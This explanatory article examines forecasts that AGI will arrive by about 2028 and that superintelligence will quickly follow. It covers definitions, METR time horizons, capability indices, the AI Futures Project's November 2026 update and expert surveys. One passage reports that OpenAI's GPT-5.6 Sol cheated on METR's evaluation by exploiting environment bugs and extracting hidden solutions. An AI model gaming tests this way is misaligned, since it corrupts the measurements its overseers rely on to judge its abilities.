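# AGI within two years, and whether superintelligence would quickly follow

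## What is being forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. There is no agreed test for either, and forecasters use their own definitions, which is a large part of why published forecasts range from 2027 into the next century.

Public debate in late 2026 often conflates the claim that AGI will probably arrive within about two years, by the end of 2028, with the claim that superintelligence will follow soon after, perhaps within months. A person can hold either without the other. Someone might expect AGI in 2028 and then a decade of slow progress while developers wait for chips and experiments. It is also possible to expect AGI to arrive no earlier than 2045 but to bring very abrupt change when it does.

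A forecast date for superintelligence depends on both when AGI arrives and how quickly superintelligence follows. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and, if it does, gives superintelligence a 50% chance of following within a year. The chance that both happen is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, or 20%. If new evidence raised the chance of AGI to 80%, the chance of both would rise to 40%, provided the forecaster's 50% estimate stayed the same.

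The 50% in that sum is the chance of a quick follow-up if AGI arrives early, which may differ from the chance in general. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, links early arrival with fast follow-up. Self-improvement was at least as steep as the group had assumed in its earlier work in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of runs where AI overtook the best human coders in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, wasn't sure that the correlation is real. He noted that if AGI comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, which could also make the next step extremely fast.

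The idea of a rapid step from AGI to superintelligence is about sixty years old. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design an even better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified "takeoffs" from human-level AI to superintelligence as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries). He expressed the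 rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further gains. Superintelligence within a year of AGI would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, though the AI Futures Project calls it fast.

### Definitions and the dates they give

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Many people use that definition, or a stricter version with "all" in place of "most". Neither version specifies what the system may cost to run, whether physical labour counts, or whether the system has to beat an average worker or an excellent one. Two forecasters who use the same definition can therefore give dates a decade apart even if they agree about the technology.

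The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" with strong track records, closed most of those gaps in its survey of April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. This standard is very demanding because it covers every such occupation. An AI that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would still fail if it lagged in one obscure desk job. The median expert's date for AGI under this definition was 2050.

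Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, sets a much lower bar in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single system has to pass several tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy, including a fairly lenient Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a human), the mathematics section of the SAT and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A harder companion question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges are told to ask difficult questions. In early 2025, the site's median forecast was October 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032, almost five years later, for the harder version.

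The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for machines outperforming humans "in every possible task" was 2047, while the median for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording more than the respondents' views about machines.

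For this reason the group mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. Two of them recur throughout the debate:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The group's model requires a SAR to take over all coding and to match the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing. A SAR could still be a poor lawyer.
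- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a TED-AI with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though it need not do them all at the same time.

Superintelligence is a higher level on the same scale. The group defines it as AI that outperforms the best humans by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional.

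The meaning of "within months of AGI" depends on which milestone the months are counted from. If a SAR comes first, AI systems could be building their own successors before any system meets a broad definition of AGI. The same sequence of events would then count as a slower takeoff when measured from the SAR than when measured from TED-AI. Writers also label the same milestone differently. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, has treated TED-AI as his working definition of AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies the word "superintelligence" to both SAR and TED-AI, so his "substantial chance" of superintelligence in 2027 refers to systems that Lifland would class as AGI or as something short of it.

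How quickly superintelligence would follow AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined, so forecasts of takeoff speed are hard to compare without checking the definition each one uses. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could handle an open-ended range of topics, tasks and languages, and they counted this generality as enough despite its flaws. If they are right, the claim that superintelligence would quickly follow looks doubtful, because three years have passed without it. If AGI instead means a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation, the remaining distance to superintelligence is short almost by definition, because AI abilities are uneven and such a system will probably be far beyond human level in many of those occupations already.

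A forecast can also be about when a system will exist or when it will have effects. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when some AI has a given capability, when it changes anything in the physical world, and the "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. He separately forecast when AI would take over half of those jobs, which in his central scenario could come up to a decade later.

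### How to read a timeline

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date of some milestone. A single year quoted from it could be the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the milestone will have happened. The two can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster assigns 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 5% to 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, even though it has only a 20% chance, and the median is the end of 2030.

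*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known case of confusion between a forecast's most likely year (its mode) and its median. It tells a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the title as a prediction. The team gave 2027 as their most likely year, but their medians were later, with 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's dates had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that the median moved later before publication. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and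 would have been annoying to change, and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". When the group later published new forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians, which exaggerated how far the group's forecasts had moved.

The mode usually comes before the median in these forecasts because the predicted date can't be earlier than the present but could be many decades away. For example, Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the full automation of coding gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance only by 2085. The model's median was late 2030, but Lifland used his own judgment to add a year and a half, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and possible shortages of training data.

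Some forecasts are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. (Strictly, the condition was that a majority of the panel agree that AGI exists.) Someone who held both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% some years later.

The forecasts of November 2026 depend on a different condition. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That assumption may well fail. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown among frontier laboratories. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. If a forecaster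 gives AGI a 60% chance by some date with no slowdown, and a one-in-three chance to a slowdown that rules it out by then, the overall chance is 40%. Lifland and colleagues themselves urge a pause. If one happens and 2027 passes without a SAR, their forecast will not have been tested.

Medians from separate questions also can't simply be added together. In early 2025, a third Metaculus question, on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, had a median of 42.2 months. Adding that to the October 2027 median for weak AGI puts superintelligence in spring 2031, more than a year before the site's median for the harder version of general AI. Probably nobody believed this. Different people had answered different questions, and the forecasts for each had a long tail.

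### The two yardsticks

Much of the evidence for and against short timelines comes from two measurements. The first is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

METR starts by paying skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task, and for some tasks METR relies on expert estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

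p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β were 1, the AI would succeed on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon, and its horizon at 80% reliability would be a quarter of the 50% figure. This is why the success rate always has to accompany the number.

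The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on the time needed by a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who knows the code. The figure applies to the kind of work on which METR measured it. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer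 use 40 to 100 times lower.

The same note put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Small differences between models therefore mean little. The trend over years is more useful, and in the original paper horizons doubled roughly every seven months. Horizons are even harder to measure for the newest models because few of the tasks are long enough for them to fail. This makes the estimates more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR now marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research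 were also getting harder to measure.

The second yardstick is a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one built from 41 benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, so comparing models released several years apart requires linking old tests to new ones. Epoch does this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, their results on B show how much harder C is than A.

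*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index. The method assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of a × (C − D), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. The method finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

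The resulting number has no natural unit, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Twenty points is thus the gap between a leading model of mid-2024 and one of August 2025. It makes sense to ask how many points a year the best models gain and whether that rate has changed, but a model that scores 150 isn't 15% better than one that scores 130, just as 30 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 15.

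Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. An outside summary page, *Epoch AI*, describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't comparable, and outsiders can't recompute the AECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) nevertheless relies on it for a central finding, quoted in The Indian Express, that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This comparison assumes that a point gained at the top of the scale equals a point gained lower down, and it doesn't show how much of the faster growth came from AI doing the research.

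## The view that AGI is about two years away

People who expect AGI by about the end of 2028 mostly argue from trends. AI abilities have risen steadily on several measures, and faster since 2024. They think this rise needs to continue for only another two years or so to produce AI that can do the work of researchers and other professionals. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that AGI is on course for the late 2020s unless models can reach the top of METR's and Epoch AI's tests without being AGI, or the recent pace is temporary and will slow a lot in 2026 and 2027.

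### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest forecast of this kind extends METR's time horizon into the future. METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May 2026, was at least 16 hours. December 2028 is 31 months later. If the horizon doubles every four months, that leaves room for 31/4 = 7.75 doublings:

16 × 2^7.75 ≈ 3,400 hours

This is about 1.7 years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year. If the horizon instead doubles every seven months, as it did in METR's original paper, it doubles only 4.4 times and reaches about 340 hours, or two months of full-time work.

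An AI that completes half of all software projects that take a skilled person 1.7 years could probably do much of an AI company's engineering with little help. One with a two-month horizon would be more like a good contractor who still needs someone to plan the larger project. Both horizons are for 50% reliability. At 80% reliability they would be a quarter as long, about 850 hours on the fast trend and 85 on the slow one, if success falls off with project length as gently as in the earlier example, where β is 1.

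There's decent evidence that the faster rate has held recently. When METR revised its estimates in January 2026, it found that horizons were doubling about every three and a half months among recent models. *METR Time Horizons* converts this to roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old estimate, and notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later tested for acceleration more formally. It fitted several kinds of curve to past results on four capability measures, then compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

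Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. This worked very well for mathematics and programming, and it was cheap at first, so companies could increase their spending on it quickly.

Reinforcement learning's small share of training compute is also a reason to expect a slowdown. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold twice, but further growth then has to wait for more chips. *METR Time Horizons* therefore gives a slowdown in 2026 and 2027 as its best guess. Even then, it calculates, two years of unusually fast growth would have made horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have. That gain equals about two years of ordinary progress, so even a temporary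 burst would have brought AGI closer.

The essay also gives a reason forecasts often put a lot of probability on the next few years and spread the rest thinly over decades. Much of AI progress has come from companies buying more chips each year. Continuing at that rate after about 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress would depend on slower gains in efficiency.

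The extrapolation's starting point is much less certain than the trend. METR calls its readings above 16 hours unreliable because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks in its suite were that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions, and its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted those attempts. The uncertainty was already large without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

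Because the growth is exponential, though, a wrong starting point has a limited effect on the forecast. If the true horizon in May 2026 was 8 hours instead of 16, the four-month doubling trend would reach every later milestone four months later. A fourfold error would add eight months. An error in the doubling time is more serious because it throws the forecast dates off further with every doubling.

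METR published a newer measurement on 20 November 2026, for which Kinniment and colleagues added far longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate, 40 hours in November 2026 would become about 4,900 hours, or two and a half working years, by December 2028. With a seven-month doubling time, it would become about 480 hours, or nearly three working months.

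The new reading also provides a rough check on the old extrapolation. Starting from 16 hours in May, a four-month doubling time gives 45 hours by November, and a seven-month doubling time gives 29. The new reading, a working week, is closer to 45. This only weakly supports the faster trend, because the two readings come from different sets of tasks and the May reading was a lower bound.

What an AI can do in a working week also depends heavily on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, horizons are around 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and a third to half as long on tasks picked at random from AI companies' work. If those ratios still hold, a horizon of 40 hours on METR's suite would mean 800 hours of easily checked programming but only 13 to 20 hours of ordinary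 company work. METR's new tasks also showed a gap between programming and judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what AI can do there.

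People who expect AGI by 2028 reply that they expect AI that is good at programming and experiments to speed up the research that would fix its other weaknesses, so they don't rely on extrapolation alone to predict AI that is good at every kind of work. In *METR Time Horizons*, this speedup happens when time horizons reach about six months, which the fast trend would produce in early 2028. AI would then roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies, progress would accelerate, and broadly human-level AI would follow in 2028 or 2029.

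In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of the public ones, but probably not by enough to have six-month horizons. If METR's estimate is right, the feedback began more than a year earlier than the essay expected, and with much less capable models.

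### The AI Futures Project's November update

METR's finding is the main reason the AI Futures Project's forecasts changed so much in less than three months. In August 2026, the project wrote that its timelines had barely moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027.

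Their calculation starts from METR's estimate of a doubling and its guess that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The group converts the estimate and the guess to an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 times. One way to get about the same number is to treat the 80% as a share of the doubling on a multiplicative scale, which gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. The same calculation with METR's lower and upper figures gives 1.2 and 2.4.

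An acceleration of 1.7 was a big surprise to the group. Even in Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive one, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. The acceleration also put the real world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. That February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

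The group then estimated the arrival of a SAR in six ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 | The recent rate of AI progress |
| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Workers' estimates of their own productivity |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings of its research tasks |
| Uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | ECI scores and estimates of uplift |
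| Tom Davidson's takeoff model | Some time in 2027 | An assumed software intelligence explosion |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 | METR's estimate of AI-attributable acceleration |

The research-taste method projects an estimate of AI's current research taste forward at the recent rate until it reaches the level of a SAR. The result is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs. The method makes the cautious assumption that AI won't speed up research any more than it already has. It still gives a date in 2027 because recent progress has been faster than the historical average.

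For labour uplift, the group extends an exponential curve through workers' reports of how much more productive AI makes them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated an average uplift of around 12 times, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR collected the figures through informal Slack polls and interviews. The group thinks an exponential curve may rise too slowly, but also that the workers' reports may be too optimistic. This method gives the latest date of the six.

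The automation-levels method uses an index from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does at different levels of autonomy. The share that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. An obvious weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

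The date projected from figures like these depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 100% in about February 2028. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same two points passes 95% in about March 2027. The group's date of late 2027 falls between the two. Even an AI that led all the work under supervision would not yet be a SAR, which wouldn't need the supervisors.

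In the method based on index points, the group infers that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index now increases uplift by a larger factor than it used to. Suppose that one more point used to raise uplift by 5% and now raises it by 10%. If that trend continues, later points will raise it by 15% and then 20%, so uplift will grow faster than exponentially even if the index rises at a constant rate. Using workers' own reports of past uplift, the group gets a date of December 2027. If it assumes instead that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the whole increase must have happened within twelve months, which implies steeper growth and a date of July 2027.

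Davidson's takeoff model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can speed up its own development through software alone. The model doesn't date a SAR directly, but a SAR would have to come before superintelligence, and so in 2027.

The group's last method used its own simulation, the AI Futures Model. Each run of the model uses different guesses for unknown quantities, such as how quickly research taste improves. The group kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. They usually start with better research taste than the simple extrapolation does, and in the median case AI already matches a median human researcher in September 2026. They also allow AI to accelerate research further as it improves. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median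 date moved later, because in most of the runs selected on the November figure alone, the speedup had been growing faster than the two figures imply.

February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table. Filtering the runs this way assumes that the model is correct and that the world is following one of its rare fast paths. But when an event happens that the model gave less than a 4% chance, that is also evidence of a flaw in the model. If the model is flawed, some of the remaining runs may match METR's estimate for reasons unrelated to what is happening at Anthropic.

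Lifland and colleagues discuss several hypotheses for why the model failed, including wrong parameter values and wrong structural assumptions, but they describe the analysis as highly preliminary and could not reach strong conclusions. They also say that they published quickly because of the urgency and that the modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main result. The group has also made large corrections in the other direction. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* with one that put the full automation of coding three to five years later.

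The final forecast combines these methods with the forecasters' own judgement. They think that without a deliberate slowdown, a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) has a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster. If TED-AI counts as AGI, as Lifland thinks it does, the group puts the chance of AGI within fourteen months at roughly even. That is considerably sooner than the two years in most public discussion.

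Mowshowitz, who agrees that timelines should get shorter, still puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If there's no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default outcome. He also thinks much of the sudden change in November came from people who should have updated their views months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same thing.

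### What the developers say

The heads of the leading AI companies have given dates like these for some time. In a speech in India in February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world may be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* reports that he also said more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. As evidence, he cited new results in theoretical physics and First Proof, an event at which an OpenAI model solved seven of ten research-level mathematics problems that had no published proof.

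Altman didn't define "early versions", so the claim is hard to check. His statement about intellectual capacity is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the total amount of thinking and not its quality. A very large number of AI systems, each somewhat worse than a human professional, might be enough to make it true.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used to be more cautious. At the same summit in India, he questioned whether current AI designs could reach AGI at all. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces how his dates changed. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, possibly sooner. In October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it could take two to three years, so 2028 or 2029, and added that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

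His latest estimate still depends on solving problems he considers open. In April he had listed several: models don't keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and make basic mistakes in reasoning. He has grown more confident partly because of progress in AI agents, which can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward its target of building an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Such a system could be similar to a SAR, but it wouldn't have to be better than the best human researchers to meet the target.

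Anthropic has given the earliest date, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Amodei had earlier used that term for AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction that could be proven wrong, but calls it unlikely to come true.

All of these companies benefit when investors, customers and governments believe AGI is near. Altman gave his speech the day after OpenAI announced a partnership with Tata Group to build data centres in India, starting at 100 megawatts and growing to a gigawatt. Anthropic had recently gone public when METR's reports came out in November. Hassabis has acknowledged a different motive for some of his urgent language, which was to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

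The usual reply is that the companies can see models that nobody else can. METR's investigation partly supports this. It found that Anthropic had trained three models between July and October 2026 that it hadn't released, and that the acceleration depended partly on them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That conclusion no longer holds when the internal models are included. In its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had also reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, about six weeks before METR published its estimate of about 2 times.

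So the developers probably know more than outsiders about the next few months, but it's less clear that this helps them forecast 2028. A model that finished training in October 2026 shows how good public models may be in early 2027. Predicting what AI will be like two years later still requires extrapolation, which METR and Epoch AI can do about as well as the companies can.

### How independent the evidence is

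The six methods in the AI Futures Project's table agree within about a year and a half, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Nearly every row depends on Anthropic, through METR's estimate of the company's progress, its employees' reports about themselves, or its own ratings of its research. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR overestimated its acceleration, most of the dates would move later together.

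At the low end of METR's own range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI's contribution is about 1.2 times. The group assumed that level for May 2026 in its more cautious filter. If the world didn't reach it until November, it would be at least six months behind the forecast, and the trend toward a SAR would also be less steep.

Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published report. According to one of its founders, that evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the frustration of critics who already doubted that METR could hold Anthropic to account while relying on it for access. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and finds the results alarming,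 agrees that the debate urgently needs much more concrete evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers another explanation for part of the acceleration, having at first largely endorsed METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute, and he thinks a company whose researchers had become more productive would give them more compute for experiments. He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the growth rate of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. If the two effects multiply, AI and everything else would account for a factor of about 1.5 in METR's 1.9. The AI Futures Project's 1.7 would then be too high, though there would still be a substantial acceleration to explain.

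Data from OpenAI suggest a smaller uplift than Anthropic's employees report. In a survey described in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher would have traded 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speedup of about 1.3 times, far below the 12 times in Anthropic's polls. The two figures aren't fully comparable. By his account, the OpenAI researchers were comparing the newest agents with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so 1.3 leaves out whatever help the older model already gave. Even so, it would be hard to extrapolate from numbers that low to a date in mid-2028.

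The evidence for fast progress in general comes from more sources. METR's November reading includes an OpenAI model, and Epoch AI found acceleration across the field before METR had begun its work at Anthropic. Neither shows that AI is causing the acceleration, but both support the simpler argument that if the trend since 2024 continues for two more years, AI will be able to complete very long technical tasks. The AI Futures Model isn't fully independent evidence even for this argument, because the AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to set the point at which AI could take over coding.

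OpenAI's records of its own research provide a test that doesn't rely on data from METR or Anthropic. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to these four figures, with three and six hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% time horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled in about five months, close to METR's recent rate. The October horizon is about one-seventeenth of the working week that METR found on its own tasks.

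These are rough numbers from little data, and the mix of tasks may have changed over those seven months. But if the same growth continued until December 2028, the horizon on OpenAI's research tasks would be about 85 hours, or two working weeks. An AI that could do half of such tasks alone would be extremely useful to a research team, and might well speed up the trend. Its horizon would still be far shorter than the two and a half working years that METR's latest figures imply for the same date.

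## The view that AGI is further off

People who expect AGI in the 2030s or later mostly accept that AI is improving quickly. They think current systems lack an ability that more training of the same kind won't provide, or that companies will run short of chips, power or money before they reach AGI. Some also expect companies or governments to slow development on purpose.

### What the surveys found

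Four forecasts come up often in this debate. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in spring 2026. AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, released its latest results that September as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives the Metaculus forecast as of February 2026. In the oldest forecast, Samotsvety (2023), eight members of a highly regarded forecasting team gave dates for AGI.

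| Forecast | Date of answers | Respondents | What counts as AGI | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
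| Metaculus | February 2026 | About 2,000 forecasters | Probably the site's harder test, described earlier | 2033 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Eight forecasters | Passes a very demanding Turing test | 2041 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, which implies a 20% chance overall. Their median forecast for when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time on METR's tests was 2030. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that reliability. Reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take 17 months, until September 2027. The median expert must have expected a marked slowdown or given the trend little weight.

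A slowdown in time horizons explains only part of the panel's late date for AGI. The median superforecaster expected the eight-hour milestone in 2028 and AGI in 2047. Subtracting medians from separate questions gives only a rough gap, but one of about nineteen years suggests that these forecasters see programming as a small part of what AGI requires. Even so, the experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank above technologies like electricity in its effect on society.

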